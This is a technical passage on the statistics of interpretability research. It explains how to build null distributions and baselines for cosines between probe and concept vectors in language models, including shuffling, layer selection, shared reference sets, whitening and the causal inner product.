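Some tests of probe accuracy save time by fitting the probe once and resampling only the texts used to score it. This shortcut can't produce a null distribution for a cosine, because the probe's weights stay fixed and every resample gives the same value. The probe has to be refitted to each set of shuffled labels.

The shortcut also causes errors in tests of accuracy. Florian Braun measured these errors in *Excess Separability* (2026). He wanted to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training, by fitting a probe to separate them from questions it had not seen. He simulated activations without this contamination, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs. The table gives the false-positive rates of several versions of the test.

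| Choice in the test | False-positive rate with the flawed version | False-positive rate with the better version |
|---|---|---|
| Resample questions with the probe held fixed, or refit it to permuted labels | 0.030 to 0.087 | 0.020 to 0.025 |
| Estimate the baseline from half as many questions, or from the same number | 0.217 | 0.067 |
| Subtract a text-only probe's accuracy from the best layer's, or compare layers with one another | 0.030 to 0.988 | 0.000 to 0.025 |

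The half-size baseline failed in only one of Braun's two simulators. The individual rates are rough because he ran at most 60 simulated datasets per setting. The last row has the widest range because the text-only probe becomes less accurate as it receives more input features. The flawed version rejected 3% of true null hypotheses with 96 features and almost all of them with 1,200.

The baseline probes need the same number of examples as the real probe because sample size affects both accuracy and direction. Their data should also be equally informative. Eftekharizadeh checked this for his shuffled hint labels, using 200 shuffles per fold. In every shuffle, the data determined the effects of the answer options at least as well as the real data did, so the baseline was not at a disadvantage.

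A ridge probe can be refitted quickly to shuffled labels because its weights are a fixed matrix times the labels. A researcher can compute the matrix once and multiply it by each new list of labels. In Braun's timing, with 1,000 questions per group and 2,048 coordinates, the initial computation took 6.5 seconds and each shuffle about 1.2 milliseconds. He estimates that 2,000 shuffles with full refitting would take 1.9 hours. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression or when the penalty is chosen again for each shuffle.

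Braun's test passed simulations but was unreliable on real models. It subtracts an estimated baseline, and re-estimating that baseline with different random splits changed the result more than shuffling the labels did. His one significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once he included this variation. A cosine test that subtracts an estimated baseline would also need to account for variation between splits.

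### Repeating the choice of layer and position

Researchers often fit probes at every layer and report the best one, which raises the score even for meaningless directions. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, compared their detector of rule violations with random directions selected in the same way. On their main benchmark, the random directions ranked compliant cases above violations 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance without selection.

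Cosines have the same problem. Suppose the null standard deviation is 0.061 at every layer, as in the middle row of the regularisation table. At a layer chosen in advance, the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.15 is about 1.3%. Across 32 independent layers, the probability of at least one such cosine is about 35%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true probability is lower. Shuffling accounts for the dependence if each shuffle uses the same labels at all layers.

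Each shuffle must use the original selection rule, which is not always to take the largest cosine. If the original layer was chosen for the probe's accuracy on held-out texts, each shuffle should find its own most accurate layer and record the cosine there, and the same applies to token positions. The selected layer can differ between shuffles. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes the corresponding point about features. Its largest observed difference was 31.55, while the largest differences in 200 label permutations averaged 1.43, and the comparison is valid even if a different feature has the largest difference each time.

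Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, applied this procedure in full. They took 16 subjects from a multiple-choice exam, labelled eight as knowledge and eight as reasoning, and looked for a difference in the activations of five models. They measured activations at three kinds of site in every layer, which gave between 96 and 192 sites, or cells, per model. There are 12,870 ways to label eight of 16 subjects as knowledge. For each one, they did the following:

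1. Recompute, at every cell, how far apart the two group means are relative to the spread within the groups.
2. Select the cell with the largest value.
3. Refit the probe at that cell, testing it only on subjects left out of its training.

Comparing the observed maximum with the maxima from all labellings changed whether the results were significant for some models. In OLMo 3 7B, 90 of the 96 cells were individually significant after correction for multiple tests, but the p-value for the maximum was 0.072, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01. The refitted probes met that threshold in all five models, but a probe given only the prompt text did nearly as well.

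They also show why the shuffle has to respect the grouping of the data. As a control, they split the subjects alphabetically, which should be a meaningless distinction. When they shuffled the labels of individual questions and let the same subjects appear in both training and testing, the probe for OLMo gave p = 0.0001 because it could identify the subjects. When they held out and relabelled whole subjects, the p-value was 0.228.

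Both Braun's study and this one calibrate separability scores, which measure how well activations distinguish two groups. Neither gives a null distribution for a cosine, so their false-positive rates and p-values do not measure how often two probes would have a cosine of 0.15 by chance. A researcher can use the same procedures for cosines by recording the cosine of each refitted probe instead of its score.

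### Why a steering-vector baseline does not fit a probe

The sign-flipped vectors of Luo and colleagues are averages of pair differences, as is the steering vector that they tested. A classifier fitted to the same flipped pairs would weight the directions differently, so its null needs its own shuffles. A comparison between a probe and a steering vector needs yet another null. If a researcher fits the two to separate random labellings of data with covariance S, the variance of their cosine is approximately

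d / (trace(S) × trace(S⁻¹))

This is never larger than 1/d. The table gives the standard deviations for the two examples in 4,096 dimensions, using the approximate formulas with no penalty and plenty of data.

| Pair of vectors from separate random labels | One direction with 20% of the variance | Ten directions with a thousandth of the others' variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two difference-in-means vectors | 0.20 | 0.016 |
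| Two discriminant probes | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.014 | 0.008 |

If the steering-vector baseline were reused for probes, a cosine of 0.15 would look ordinary in the first example, even though it is 9.6 standard deviations from zero there. In the second example, the same cosine would look far above chance, even though random labels often produce one that large.

The probe and the steering vector come from the same labels when a researcher checks whether two methods agree on one concept. Even meaningless labels then give similar vectors, because the probe is a transformed copy of the difference in means. In the first example, their cosine would typically be around 0.9. Each shuffle should therefore give both methods the same shuffled labels, and the observed cosine has to exceed the cosines from these shuffles.

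Different nulls can also give different results for the same probe. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe for conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory at 21 layers, using separation scores instead of cosines. In one comparison, without correction for multiple tests, the probe exceeded the shuffled-label range at four layers but the random-direction range at only one layer. Random directions that followed the activations' covariance had an even wider range. Probes fitted to shuffled labels avoid high-variance directions, which could explain why their range was the narrowest.

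To compare a probe with steering vectors on equal terms, researchers can multiply the probe direction by the covariance of the activations, a step called the Haufe transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it because raw decoder weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise. For a discriminant probe, it undoes the multiplication by S⁻¹ and returns the difference in means. In the invented model, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), the direction of the difference-in-means vector. For a heavily penalised probe, the result is not exactly the difference in means, so researchers should transform the shuffled probes the same way before computing their cosines.

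## Why unrelated concept vectors can have a cosine far from zero

The null distributions for random directions, covariance-matched draws and shuffled labels are usually centred on zero and differ mainly in width. But if the method for building two concept vectors gives them a shared component, their expected cosine is not zero, even when the concepts are unrelated. Common causes are comparing several concepts with the same neutral texts, subtracting the average over all the concepts, and using a prompt template or token position on only one side of the contrast.

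### One neutral set for two concepts

Suppose a researcher has n honest texts, n polite texts and m neutral texts, and subtracts the same neutral mean from both concept means. Suppose also that the model represents neither concept, so all three groups are random samples from one distribution of activations. Let a, b and z be the deviations of the honest, polite and neutral means from the overall mean. The concept vectors are a − z and b − z, and their expected cosine follows in three steps:

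1. The dot product is a · b − a · z − b · z + |z|². The terms a · b, a · z and b · z average zero because the groups are independent. The term |z|² averages T/m, where T is the total variance of the activations.
2. The squared length of each concept vector averages T/n + T/m.
3. Dividing the dot product by the squared length cancels T, which leaves

expected cosine ≈ (1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n / (n + m)

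If the neutral set is as large as each concept set, the expected cosine is 1/2. In thousands of dimensions, three noisy means of equal sample size are nearly the same distance from one another, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The two concept vectors are the sides that start at the neutral mean, so the angle between them is about 60 degrees.

If the neutral set is nine times as large as each concept set, the expected cosine falls to 0.1. With 100 texts per concept and 567 neutral texts, it is 0.15, so the cosine of 0.15 in the running example could be due entirely to noise. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the null distribution for concept and neutral sets of equal size has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a cosine of 0.15 would be 30 standard deviations below the mean. With nine times as many neutral texts, the same cosine would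 be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean of 0.1, compared with 9.6 under the isotropic null.

When the model does represent the concepts, more data reduces the part of the cosine that comes from sampling noise. Let r be the cosine between two independent estimates of the same concept's vector. Sampling noise then accounts for a fraction 1 − r of each vector's squared length. If the concept and neutral sets are the same size, half of that noise comes from the neutral texts, which both concepts share. Two concepts whose true directions are orthogonal therefore have an expected cosine of (1 − r)/2.

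*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured r for difference-in-means vectors built from short stories in three language models. Two vectors for the same concept, each built from 8 stories with the concept and 8 with its opposite, had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and to above 0.99 with 500. Each concept had its own opposite, so vectors for different concepts shared no texts. If the data were equally noisy but every concept used the same neutral set, the expected cosine between unrelated concepts would be about 0.3 with 8 texts per group, 0.04 with 128 and 0.003 with 500.

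The simplest remedy is to give each concept its own neutral texts, for example by splitting the neutral set at random, so that the expected cosine from noise is zero. A researcher who wants to keep a shared set can instead account for the sharing in the null distribution by pooling the two concept groups and the neutral group, relabelling the texts at random and recomputing both vectors.

### Subtracting the average concept

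Researchers who study many concepts at once often skip the neutral texts. They average the activations for each of k concepts and subtract the average over all k. This removes whatever the concepts have in common, but it also makes the vectors add up to zero, so their cosines are negative on average.

Suppose the k vectors all have length L. Their sum is zero, so the squared length of the sum is also zero. That squared length is the total of all the dot products between the vectors, including each vector's dot product with itself. The k self-products contribute kL². The other k(k − 1) products therefore have to total −kL², and their average is −L²/(k − 1). Dividing by L² gives

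average cosine = −1/(k − 1)

The formula holds for any data, as long as the vectors have equal lengths. If the concepts are all noise, it also gives the expected cosine for every pair. The value is −0.14 for 8 concepts, −0.053 for 20 and −0.001 for 1,036. At d = 4,096, the value is within one isotropic standard deviation of zero only when there are more than 65 concepts. Subtracting the average of the other k − 1 concepts, instead of all k, changes each vector's length but not its direction, so the cosines are the same.

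With three concepts, the average cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) found this angle in data from Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post. The study sorted posts into three groups by age, averaged the text embeddings in each group and subtracted the overall average, which left three vectors about 120 degrees apart. Kopteva derived the 120 degrees from the subtraction and concluded that the pattern was not independent evidence of structure. Without that derivation, the pattern could have looked like a discovery, because two random directions in the 384-dimensional embedding space would be about 90 degrees apart.

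Subtracting the average also makes each cosine depend on which other concepts are in the set. In an invented example, each of 20 emotion vectors has a coordinate of 1 or −1 along a pleasantness direction, plus a component of length 1 in a direction of its own. The table gives the cosines after subtracting the average of all 20 vectors.

| Emotions in the set | Two pleasant emotions | Two unpleasant emotions |
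|---|---|---|
| 10 pleasant, 10 unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 pleasant, 18 unpleasant | 0.76 | −0.01 |

The activations for any given emotion are the same in both rows. In the unbalanced set, the average is unpleasant, so subtracting it removes most of what the unpleasant emotions share and exaggerates what the pleasant ones share. Sofroniew and colleagues computed each emotion vector by subtracting the mean of all the other emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues criticize the method for this reason, arguing that a vector for calm, compared with mostly negative emotions, largely represents positive feeling in general rather than the contrast between calm and anxious.

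### Templates and token positions

A prompt template adds a common component to concept vectors if it appears in the concept texts but not in the neutral ones. Suppose a researcher takes the honest and polite texts from chat conversations and the neutral texts from web pages. Both concept vectors then contain the difference g between chat and web pages, which raises their cosine as text length does for French and sarcasm. If g accounts for 15% of each vector's squared length and the vectors are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is 0.15. The choice of token position can also add a common component. If the researcher records activations at the last token, and the concept prompts end with a colon while the neutral ones end with a full stop, every concept vector contains the difference between a colon and a full stop.

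Collecting more texts does not remove g, because g is a real difference between the two kinds of text. Splitting the neutral set does not remove it either, because both halves consist of web pages.

Using the same template on both sides cancels most of the common component but not necessarily all of it. Scherbakov and colleagues rebuilt the vectors for all 1,036 of their concepts in five prompt formats, using the same stories each time and the same format on both sides of each contrast. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the same concept in two different formats had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, so the format changed the directions only slightly. But the changes for different concepts lay mostly along the same few directions. Across their three models, ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the squared length of the changes, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% if the changes had pointed in random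 directions. Comparisons between concepts should therefore use one format throughout.

### Mean-centring and its successors

Mu and Viswanath (2018) improved word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, partly by subtracting the mean that the embeddings share. A steering vector made by averaging a model's activations on target texts also contains a large shared mean, that of the activations. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, adapted Mu and Viswanath's method to steering by subtracting the mean activation over a sample of the model's training data. The method needs no opposite concept, so it is useful for concepts such as story genres, which don't have one.

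They showed the effect by listing the tokens that each vector promoted most strongly in GPT-2 XL. Without mean-centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five tokens, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With mean-centring, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. They also built vectors that make a model carry out a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, at the layer they highlight, mean-centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it did not help at every layer.

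Mean-centring removes the mean of the training data, but it leaves whatever distinguishes the target texts as a group. The three genre datasets all consist of stories, so their centred vectors probably still share a component for stories as opposed to other text. Their expected cosine would then be positive even if the genres had nothing else in common.

More recent work uses closer contrasts. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues wrote a sentence or two describing it and its opposite. A language model then wrote pairs of stories with the same starting situation, characters, genre and language, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. Any component that both stories share cancels. The method also uses no neutral texts, which could otherwise give the concept vectors a common component.

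Matched pairs don't guarantee that the cosines between unrelated concept vectors will centre on zero. Stories about warmth and stories about reliability may both have happier endings than stories about their opposites, which would give the two vectors a shared component. A concept's direction can also depend somewhat on who wrote the stories. In Qwen3-8B, vectors for the same concept built from two different language models' stories had a median cosine of 0.87, even though each vector could classify the other model's stories almost perfectly. A researcher can't list every component that concept vectors might share, so it is safer to run the whole procedure on other concepts and measure the cosines.

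### Ranking a cosine among other concepts

The unrelated-concept baseline does this. To test whether u and v are unusually similar, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose K other concepts, without looking at their cosines with u or v.
2. Build a vector for each in exactly the same way as u and v, with the same number and kind of texts, the same template, token position and layer, and the same subtraction.
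3. Compute the cosine of u with each of the K vectors, and count how many are at least as large as the cosine of u with v. Call this count b.
4. Compute p = (1 + b)/(K + 1).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with v in place of u.

This ranks v among all the concepts that could have taken its place. Any component that the procedure adds to every vector also raises the reference cosines, so it doesn't make v's cosine look unusually high.

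The two ranks can differ a lot. Suppose u and v have a cosine of 0.15 and K is 200. If 64 of the reference vectors have a cosine of at least 0.15 with u, then p = 65/201, or 0.32. If 9 have a cosine of at least 0.15 with v, then p = 10/201, or 0.05. This would happen if u lay close to a direction that many concepts share and v did not. The cosine is ordinary for u but fairly unusual for v, so a researcher should report both values of p.

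Pooling the cosines of all pairs of reference concepts gives many more values, 19,900 for 200 concepts. These are useful for describing the centre and spread, but they are not independent, because a single concept vector close to the shared direction raises all 199 of its cosines.

If the vectors represent contrasts between two poles, the signs of the cosines depend on which pole comes first. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues label one contrast "warmth vs coldness", and reversing it to "coldness vs warmth" would flip the sign of all its cosines with other vectors. Unless the order of the poles has a clear meaning, the ranking should use absolute values.

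### How large the cosines between concepts are

Three studies from 2026 measured cosines within sets of concept vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines whether a model can notice when researchers add a concept vector to its activations. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, the study recorded Gemma3-27B's activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the mean activation for 100 unrelated common nouns. The cosines between the 500 vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281.

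The mean is close to zero, as expected with one prompt per concept and 100 in the shared neutral set, where noise alone gives an expected cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01. The spread is much larger than it would be for isotropic random vectors. In 5,376 dimensions, the cosines of such vectors have a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(d), or 0.0136, and the measured standard deviation is about 20 times that. By Thordsen and Schubert's measure, 1 over the average squared cosine, the 500 vectors spread out like random directions in only 12 or 13 dimensions.

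Part of the spread in the cosines comes from a single direction, which accounts for 18.4% of the variance of the normalised vectors. This direction alone would give the cosines a standard deviation of about 0.18. It seems to separate factual from uncertain content. One end promotes tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promotes "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fall towards the factual end, so two otherwise unrelated concrete nouns could have a clearly positive cosine.

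Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar spread with a different method. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, like the model in the running example. The 1,036 concept vectors at one layer together had an effective dimension of 10.3, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31, again about 20 times 1/sqrt(d). The average cosine within randomly chosen sets of concepts was about 0.07.

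The same study also reports a much higher participation ratio, which is easy to confuse with the effective dimension of the set. This ratio is computed from the squared coordinates of one concept vector at a time and measures how many coordinates that vector uses. In the middle layers, its median was in the hundreds for all three model families. A uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about 1,365, a third of d, so the concept vectors concentrate on fewer coordinates than random directions do. The ratio does not measure how similar the vectors are to one another. Treating 500, for example, as an effective dimension would give a null standard deviation of 0.045, about a seventh of the measured spread.

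The centre of the cosine distribution also varies from concept to concept. The vector for warmth had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 vectors at layer 22. Under the isotropic null, 0.163 is more than ten standard deviations from zero, so more than half of the concepts would count as significantly related to warmth. Its closest neighbours were empathy at 0.943, emotional availability at 0.887 and care at 0.850. The cosines fell gradually after that, with no gap where a researcher could put a threshold between related and unrelated concepts.

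Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found much higher centres. In one method, the model wrote ten stories for each of 20 emotions, and Jeong averaged the activations and subtracted a neutral mean. In the other, the model read three prepared passages per emotion. Across the models and methods, the average cosine between emotions ranged from 0.357 to 0.668. No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model. The lowest was 0.182, for loving and hostile, and the lowest for happy and sad was 0.322.

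A positive cosine between the happy and sad vectors does not show that small models fail to represent the two emotions as opposites. All the emotion vectors share a neutral reference, so noise alone gives a cosine of 1/2 when the neutral set is the same size as each emotion's set. Emotional stories may also differ from neutral ones in ways that all the emotions share. If the happy and sad vectors consist of a shared component plus equal and opposite steps along one axis, a cosine of 0.322 means that the shared component has about twice the squared length of the opposing one. The cosine would be negative only if the opposing component were larger.

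Subtracting the average of the 20 emotion vectors from each vector shows how little the sign of a cosine means here. The following estimates assume that all 20 vectors are equally similar to their average and that the reported pairs come from the story-writing method. In SmolLM2, where the average cosine was 0.357, the cosine between happy and sad would change from 0.322 to about −0.11. The average pair would be at −1/19, or about −0.05, so happy and sad would be only slightly less similar than two typical emotions. In the base version of Mistral 7B, the cosine between loving and hostile would change from 0.182 to about −0.53, which is far below the average. Comparing each pair with the others therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though their cosines have the same sign both before and after the subtraction.

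Jeong also compared the emotion vectors with a baseline, the average cosine among 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences. This baseline was 0.808 in SmolLM2, and Jeong took the gap between it and the emotion vectors' 0.357 as evidence of emotion-specific structure. But the emotion vectors had a neutral mean subtracted, which alone could lower their cosines. The comparison is therefore weak if the factual sentences kept their common mean, as a measurement of anisotropy requires. Factual topics put through the same procedure as the emotions would make a better baseline.

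The average cosine between concept vectors also depends on the layer. In SmolLM2, which has 24 layers, it was 0.960 for the emotion vectors at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. A baseline computed from another layer's vectors could therefore be off by more than 0.5.

The table shows where a cosine of 0.15 would fall in each set. The percentiles assume that the cosines follow a bell curve, and the spread for all pairs in Qwen3-8B is an estimate from the effective dimension.

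| Reference cosines | Centre | Spread | Position of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions, d = 4,096 | 0 | Standard deviation 0.016 | 9.6 standard deviations above the centre |
| 500 concepts, Gemma3-27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | Mean 0.032 | Standard deviation 0.281 | About the 66th percentile |
| All pairs of 1,036 concepts, Qwen3-8B (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Mean about 0.07 | Standard deviation about 0.30 | About the 60th percentile |
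| Warmth with 1,035 other concepts, Qwen3-8B (Scherbakov and colleagues) | Median 0.163 | Up to 0.943 | Just below the median |
| 20 emotions, small models (Jeong) | Means from 0.357 to 0.668 | Lowest opposite pair 0.182 | Below every reported pair of opposites |

In two of these studies, it is therefore ordinary for concept vectors to have a cosine that would almost never occur between random directions, and in the third that same cosine is unusually low.

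### Are the reference concepts really unrelated?

This baseline's weakness is that its reference concepts are often related. Warmth, empathy and honesty tend to go together in people and in stories about them, so a model that represents them accurately may well give them similar vectors. Using such concepts as the baseline treats this similarity as chance, which can make a genuine relationship look unremarkable.

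The result also depends on which concepts the researcher includes. Scherbakov and colleagues used the cosines to sort their concepts into families. The 67 concepts in the family for warmth and care had an average cosine of 0.65 with one another, compared with about 0.07 in random sets. A cosine of 0.50 between two concepts in this family would be below average for the family but very high for the whole collection. A researcher could make the two look unrelated by using the family as the reference set, or related by using a list of minerals and sports.

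Whether this is a serious problem depends on the claim. Most papers that report a cosine between two concepts use it as evidence of a specific connection, for example that a model treats flattery as a kind of dishonesty. That claim implies that flattery is closer to dishonesty than most other concepts are. If every concept has a cosine of about 0.15 with dishonesty, the vectors may have something in common, but it isn't specific to flattery.

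In Qwen3-8B, the largest shared direction in the concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues accounts for about 24% of the vectors' squared length. It separates concepts such as earning trust and collaboration from their opposites, and the researchers interpreted it as a direction for good and bad. They tested this on product reviews and found that the difference between the mean activations on five-star and one-star reviews had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of the concept vectors. Two concepts, such as warmth and correct code, can therefore have similar vectors because people approve of both. That similarity is a real property of the model, but it is a poor reason to say that the concepts are related.

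To measure how much of a cosine comes from such a direction, a researcher can scale u, v and the shared direction to length 1, then multiply the coordinates of u and v along the shared direction. If these coordinates are 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.15, which is the whole cosine in the running example. The parts of u and v that remain after removing the shared direction are then orthogonal.

A rank near the middle shows only that a pair is no closer than usual, not that the two concepts have nothing in common. Shuffling the labels is a better test of whether they carry any shared information. The baseline also doesn't show whether two concepts are the same. Warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943, but when Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from separate halves of the stories, they could distinguish every concept from its nearest neighbour. The distance to the neighbour was at least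 2.4 times the estimated noise.

### Choosing and reporting the reference set

Since no set of concepts is neutral, the researcher should make the choice hard to manipulate and easy to check. Several precautions help:

- Fix the list of reference concepts before computing any cosines. If the researcher excludes synonyms of u and v, the rule should depend on their meaning, for example a thesaurus entry or the judgement of raters, and never on the cosines themselves.
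- Use at least 100 concepts if possible. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and one unusual concept shifts every rank by about five percentage points.
- Use two reference sets, one broad and one from the same subject area as u and v. A cosine that ranks high in both is good evidence of a specific connection. One that ranks high only in the broad set may reflect nothing more than the shared subject.
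- Check that the reference vectors are as reliable as u and v. Noise pulls cosines towards the centre of the null distribution, so noisy reference vectors make a well-measured pair look more unusual than it is.
- Publish the list of concepts, the centre and spread of their cosines, and the rank of the observed cosine from both sides.

Testing a second model may add little information if its vectors come from the same texts. Scherbakov and colleagues took each concept's cosines with all the others and compared them between Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The median rank correlation between models was 0.987, so a pair's rank in one model is likely to be similar in the others. But the vectors for all three models came from the same stories, so any quirks of those stories would affect all of them. Rebuilding the vectors from independently written texts is a stronger check.

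The ranking also assumes that the researcher chose v for reasons unrelated to its cosine with u. If the researcher chose v because it was the closest of 200 candidates to u, it ranks first by construction. The researcher should then repeat the search for each reference concept and compare the observed cosine with the highest cosine from each search, as with a cosine selected from many layers.

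## When a cosine near zero is the claim

Some papers report that two concept vectors are nearly orthogonal and conclude that the model represents the two concepts separately. But under the isotropic null, random vectors are nearly orthogonal by default. In 4,096 dimensions, about 99.9% of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.05, so a cosine of 0.02 is typical of two random directions. To be closer to zero than 95% of random pairs, a cosine would have to lie within ±0.001, and most concept vectors are too noisy to measure a cosine that precisely.

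A small cosine is also common under a wider null distribution. The cosines between the 1,036 concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built in Qwen3-8B have a mean of about 0.07 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. If they follow a bell curve, about 13% of the pairs lie within ±0.05. In a label-shuffle test whose null distribution has a standard deviation of 0.14, neither a cosine of 0.02 nor one of 0.2 would be significant. A non-significant result therefore shows only that the test could not distinguish the cosine from noise.

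Sampling noise also pulls cosines towards zero. If the noise in u is independent of the noise in v, and r is again the cosine between two independent estimates of one concept's vector,

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × sqrt(r_u × r_v)

Scherbakov and colleagues measured an r of about 0.43 with 8 stories on each side. At that r, an observed cosine of 0.15 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.35. With 128 stories, the true cosine would be about 0.16. A researcher with too little data can therefore get a cosine near zero for almost any two concepts.

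### Evidence that two concepts are separate

One way to support a claim of separation is an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the cosine is large enough to matter, and the data have to rule it out:

1. Before computing anything, state the smallest cosine that would be interesting, and give a reason for it. Suppose it is 0.2.
2. Resample the texts with replacement several thousand times. Each time, rebuild both vectors and compute their cosine, corrected for noise with the formula above.
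3. Take the interval that contains the middle 90% of these cosines.
4. Claim separation only if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. If the corrected cosine in the running example is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.02, the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. This supports the claim "less than 0.2" but not "orthogonal", because the interval excludes zero. With a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23, so the result is inconclusive about whether the cosine is below 0.2.

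The other kind of evidence is a cosine well below those of related concepts. The average cosine in the warmth and care family was 0.65, so if two of its concepts had a cosine of 0.15, the model would be separating concepts that it usually represents together. The same cosine between warmth and a concept outside the family would be unremarkable. Vennemeyer and colleagues had stronger evidence for separating two kinds of agreement, because they also steered with the directions.

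### What whitening does to the null

Researchers who study orthogonality often whiten the space first. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns a chosen covariance S into the identity, so that the data vary equally in every direction. It rotates the vectors onto the eigenvectors of S, divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, and rotates back. This is the same as multiplying by S^(−1/2), so the dot product of two vectors u and v becomes u'S⁻¹v after whitening.

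For difference-in-means vectors, whitening with the within-group covariance of the activations restores the isotropic null:

1. With random labels, the difference in means δ has mean zero and covariance cS, where c depends only on the group sizes.
2. Multiplying δ by S^(−1/2) multiplies its covariance by S^(−1/2) on both sides, which gives S^(−1/2)(cS)S^(−1/2) = cI, where I is the identity matrix.
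3. A Gaussian vector with this covariance is equally likely to point in any direction, so the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(d).

In the 4,096-dimensional space where one direction carries 20% of the variance, the standard deviation falls from 0.16 before whitening to 0.016 after it.

This result requires a good estimate of S, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at d = 4,096. If the researcher estimates S from N Gaussian activations, the standard deviation after whitening is approximately

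1 / sqrt(d × (1 − d/N))

This gives 0.016 with 41,000 activations, 0.020 with 10,000 and 0.037 with 5,000. With fewer than 4,096, the estimate has no inverse. The invented two-dimensional model has this problem because the reviews within each group do not vary along (1, −1), so whitening would divide by zero. Shrinkage, a common remedy, blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. This keeps the inverse stable but leaves some of the anisotropy.

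Whitening can also remove a similarity. The cosine of 0.15 between the vectors for French text and sarcasm comes entirely from their shared direction for text length. If that direction accounts for 1% of the total variance, its variance is about 41 times that of any other direction. Whitening divides the squared coordinates along it by 41, so the cosine drops to about 0.004. The cosine would stay at 0.15 if text length had the same variance as the other directions, and would rise to about 0.41 if it had a quarter of their variance.

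The whitened cosine of 0.004 is reasonable evidence that French and sarcasm have almost nothing in common apart from text length. It is a poor guide to steering, because steering takes place in the original space, where the cosine is still 0.15.

Probe directions need to be multiplied by S^(1/2) instead of S^(−1/2). A discriminant probe is S⁻¹δ, so multiplying it by S^(1/2) gives S^(−1/2)δ, the whitened difference in means, while multiplying it by S^(−1/2) makes the anisotropy worse. The variance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues is equivalent to taking the cosine after multiplying both probes by S^(1/2).

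### The causal inner product

The best-known claim that separate concepts have orthogonal vectors depends on a particular choice of S. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe that the ordinary dot product has no special status in a language model's output layer. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last activation and that token's row in the unembedding. Transforming the rows by any invertible matrix A and the activations by the inverse transpose of A leaves every score unchanged.

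For example, two tokens with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If the second row becomes (1, 1) and every activation (x, y) becomes (x, y − x), the two scores are still x and y, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the rows is now 0.71. Training depends only on the predictions, so it can't favour either version.

Park and colleagues therefore use the meanings of concepts to choose an inner product, a generalised dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, as the language of a word and its gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once. They call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

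Orthogonality is therefore part of the definition, and what remains to be tested is whether a formula computed from the model has this property. To get a formula, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept reveals little about its value on a separable one. This leaves a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have no principle for choosing among them, so they take the simplest, which whitens the unembedding rows with the rows' own covariance.

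In Llama 2 7B, this inner product was close to zero for male-to-female and English-to-French, and far above zero for English-to-French and French-to-Spanish. The second result is more informative because whitening makes values near zero the default, so a test of the theory needs pairs that should not be orthogonal as well as pairs that should. Park, Choe and Veitch also used random word pairs as a control, and report that the differences between matched words, such as "queen" minus "king", are more parallel to the concept's direction than the differences between random words. That supports the existence of the direction, but doesn't test whether two directions are orthogonal.

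*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the finding, listing gender, translation and country-to-capital among the concepts whose directions are mutually orthogonal when the concepts are causally separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the converse, computing the same inner product between language directions and taking values near zero to indicate approximate separability. In the theory, separable concepts are orthogonal, but this does not imply that orthogonal concepts are separable. Two directions estimated from noise would also give a value near zero.

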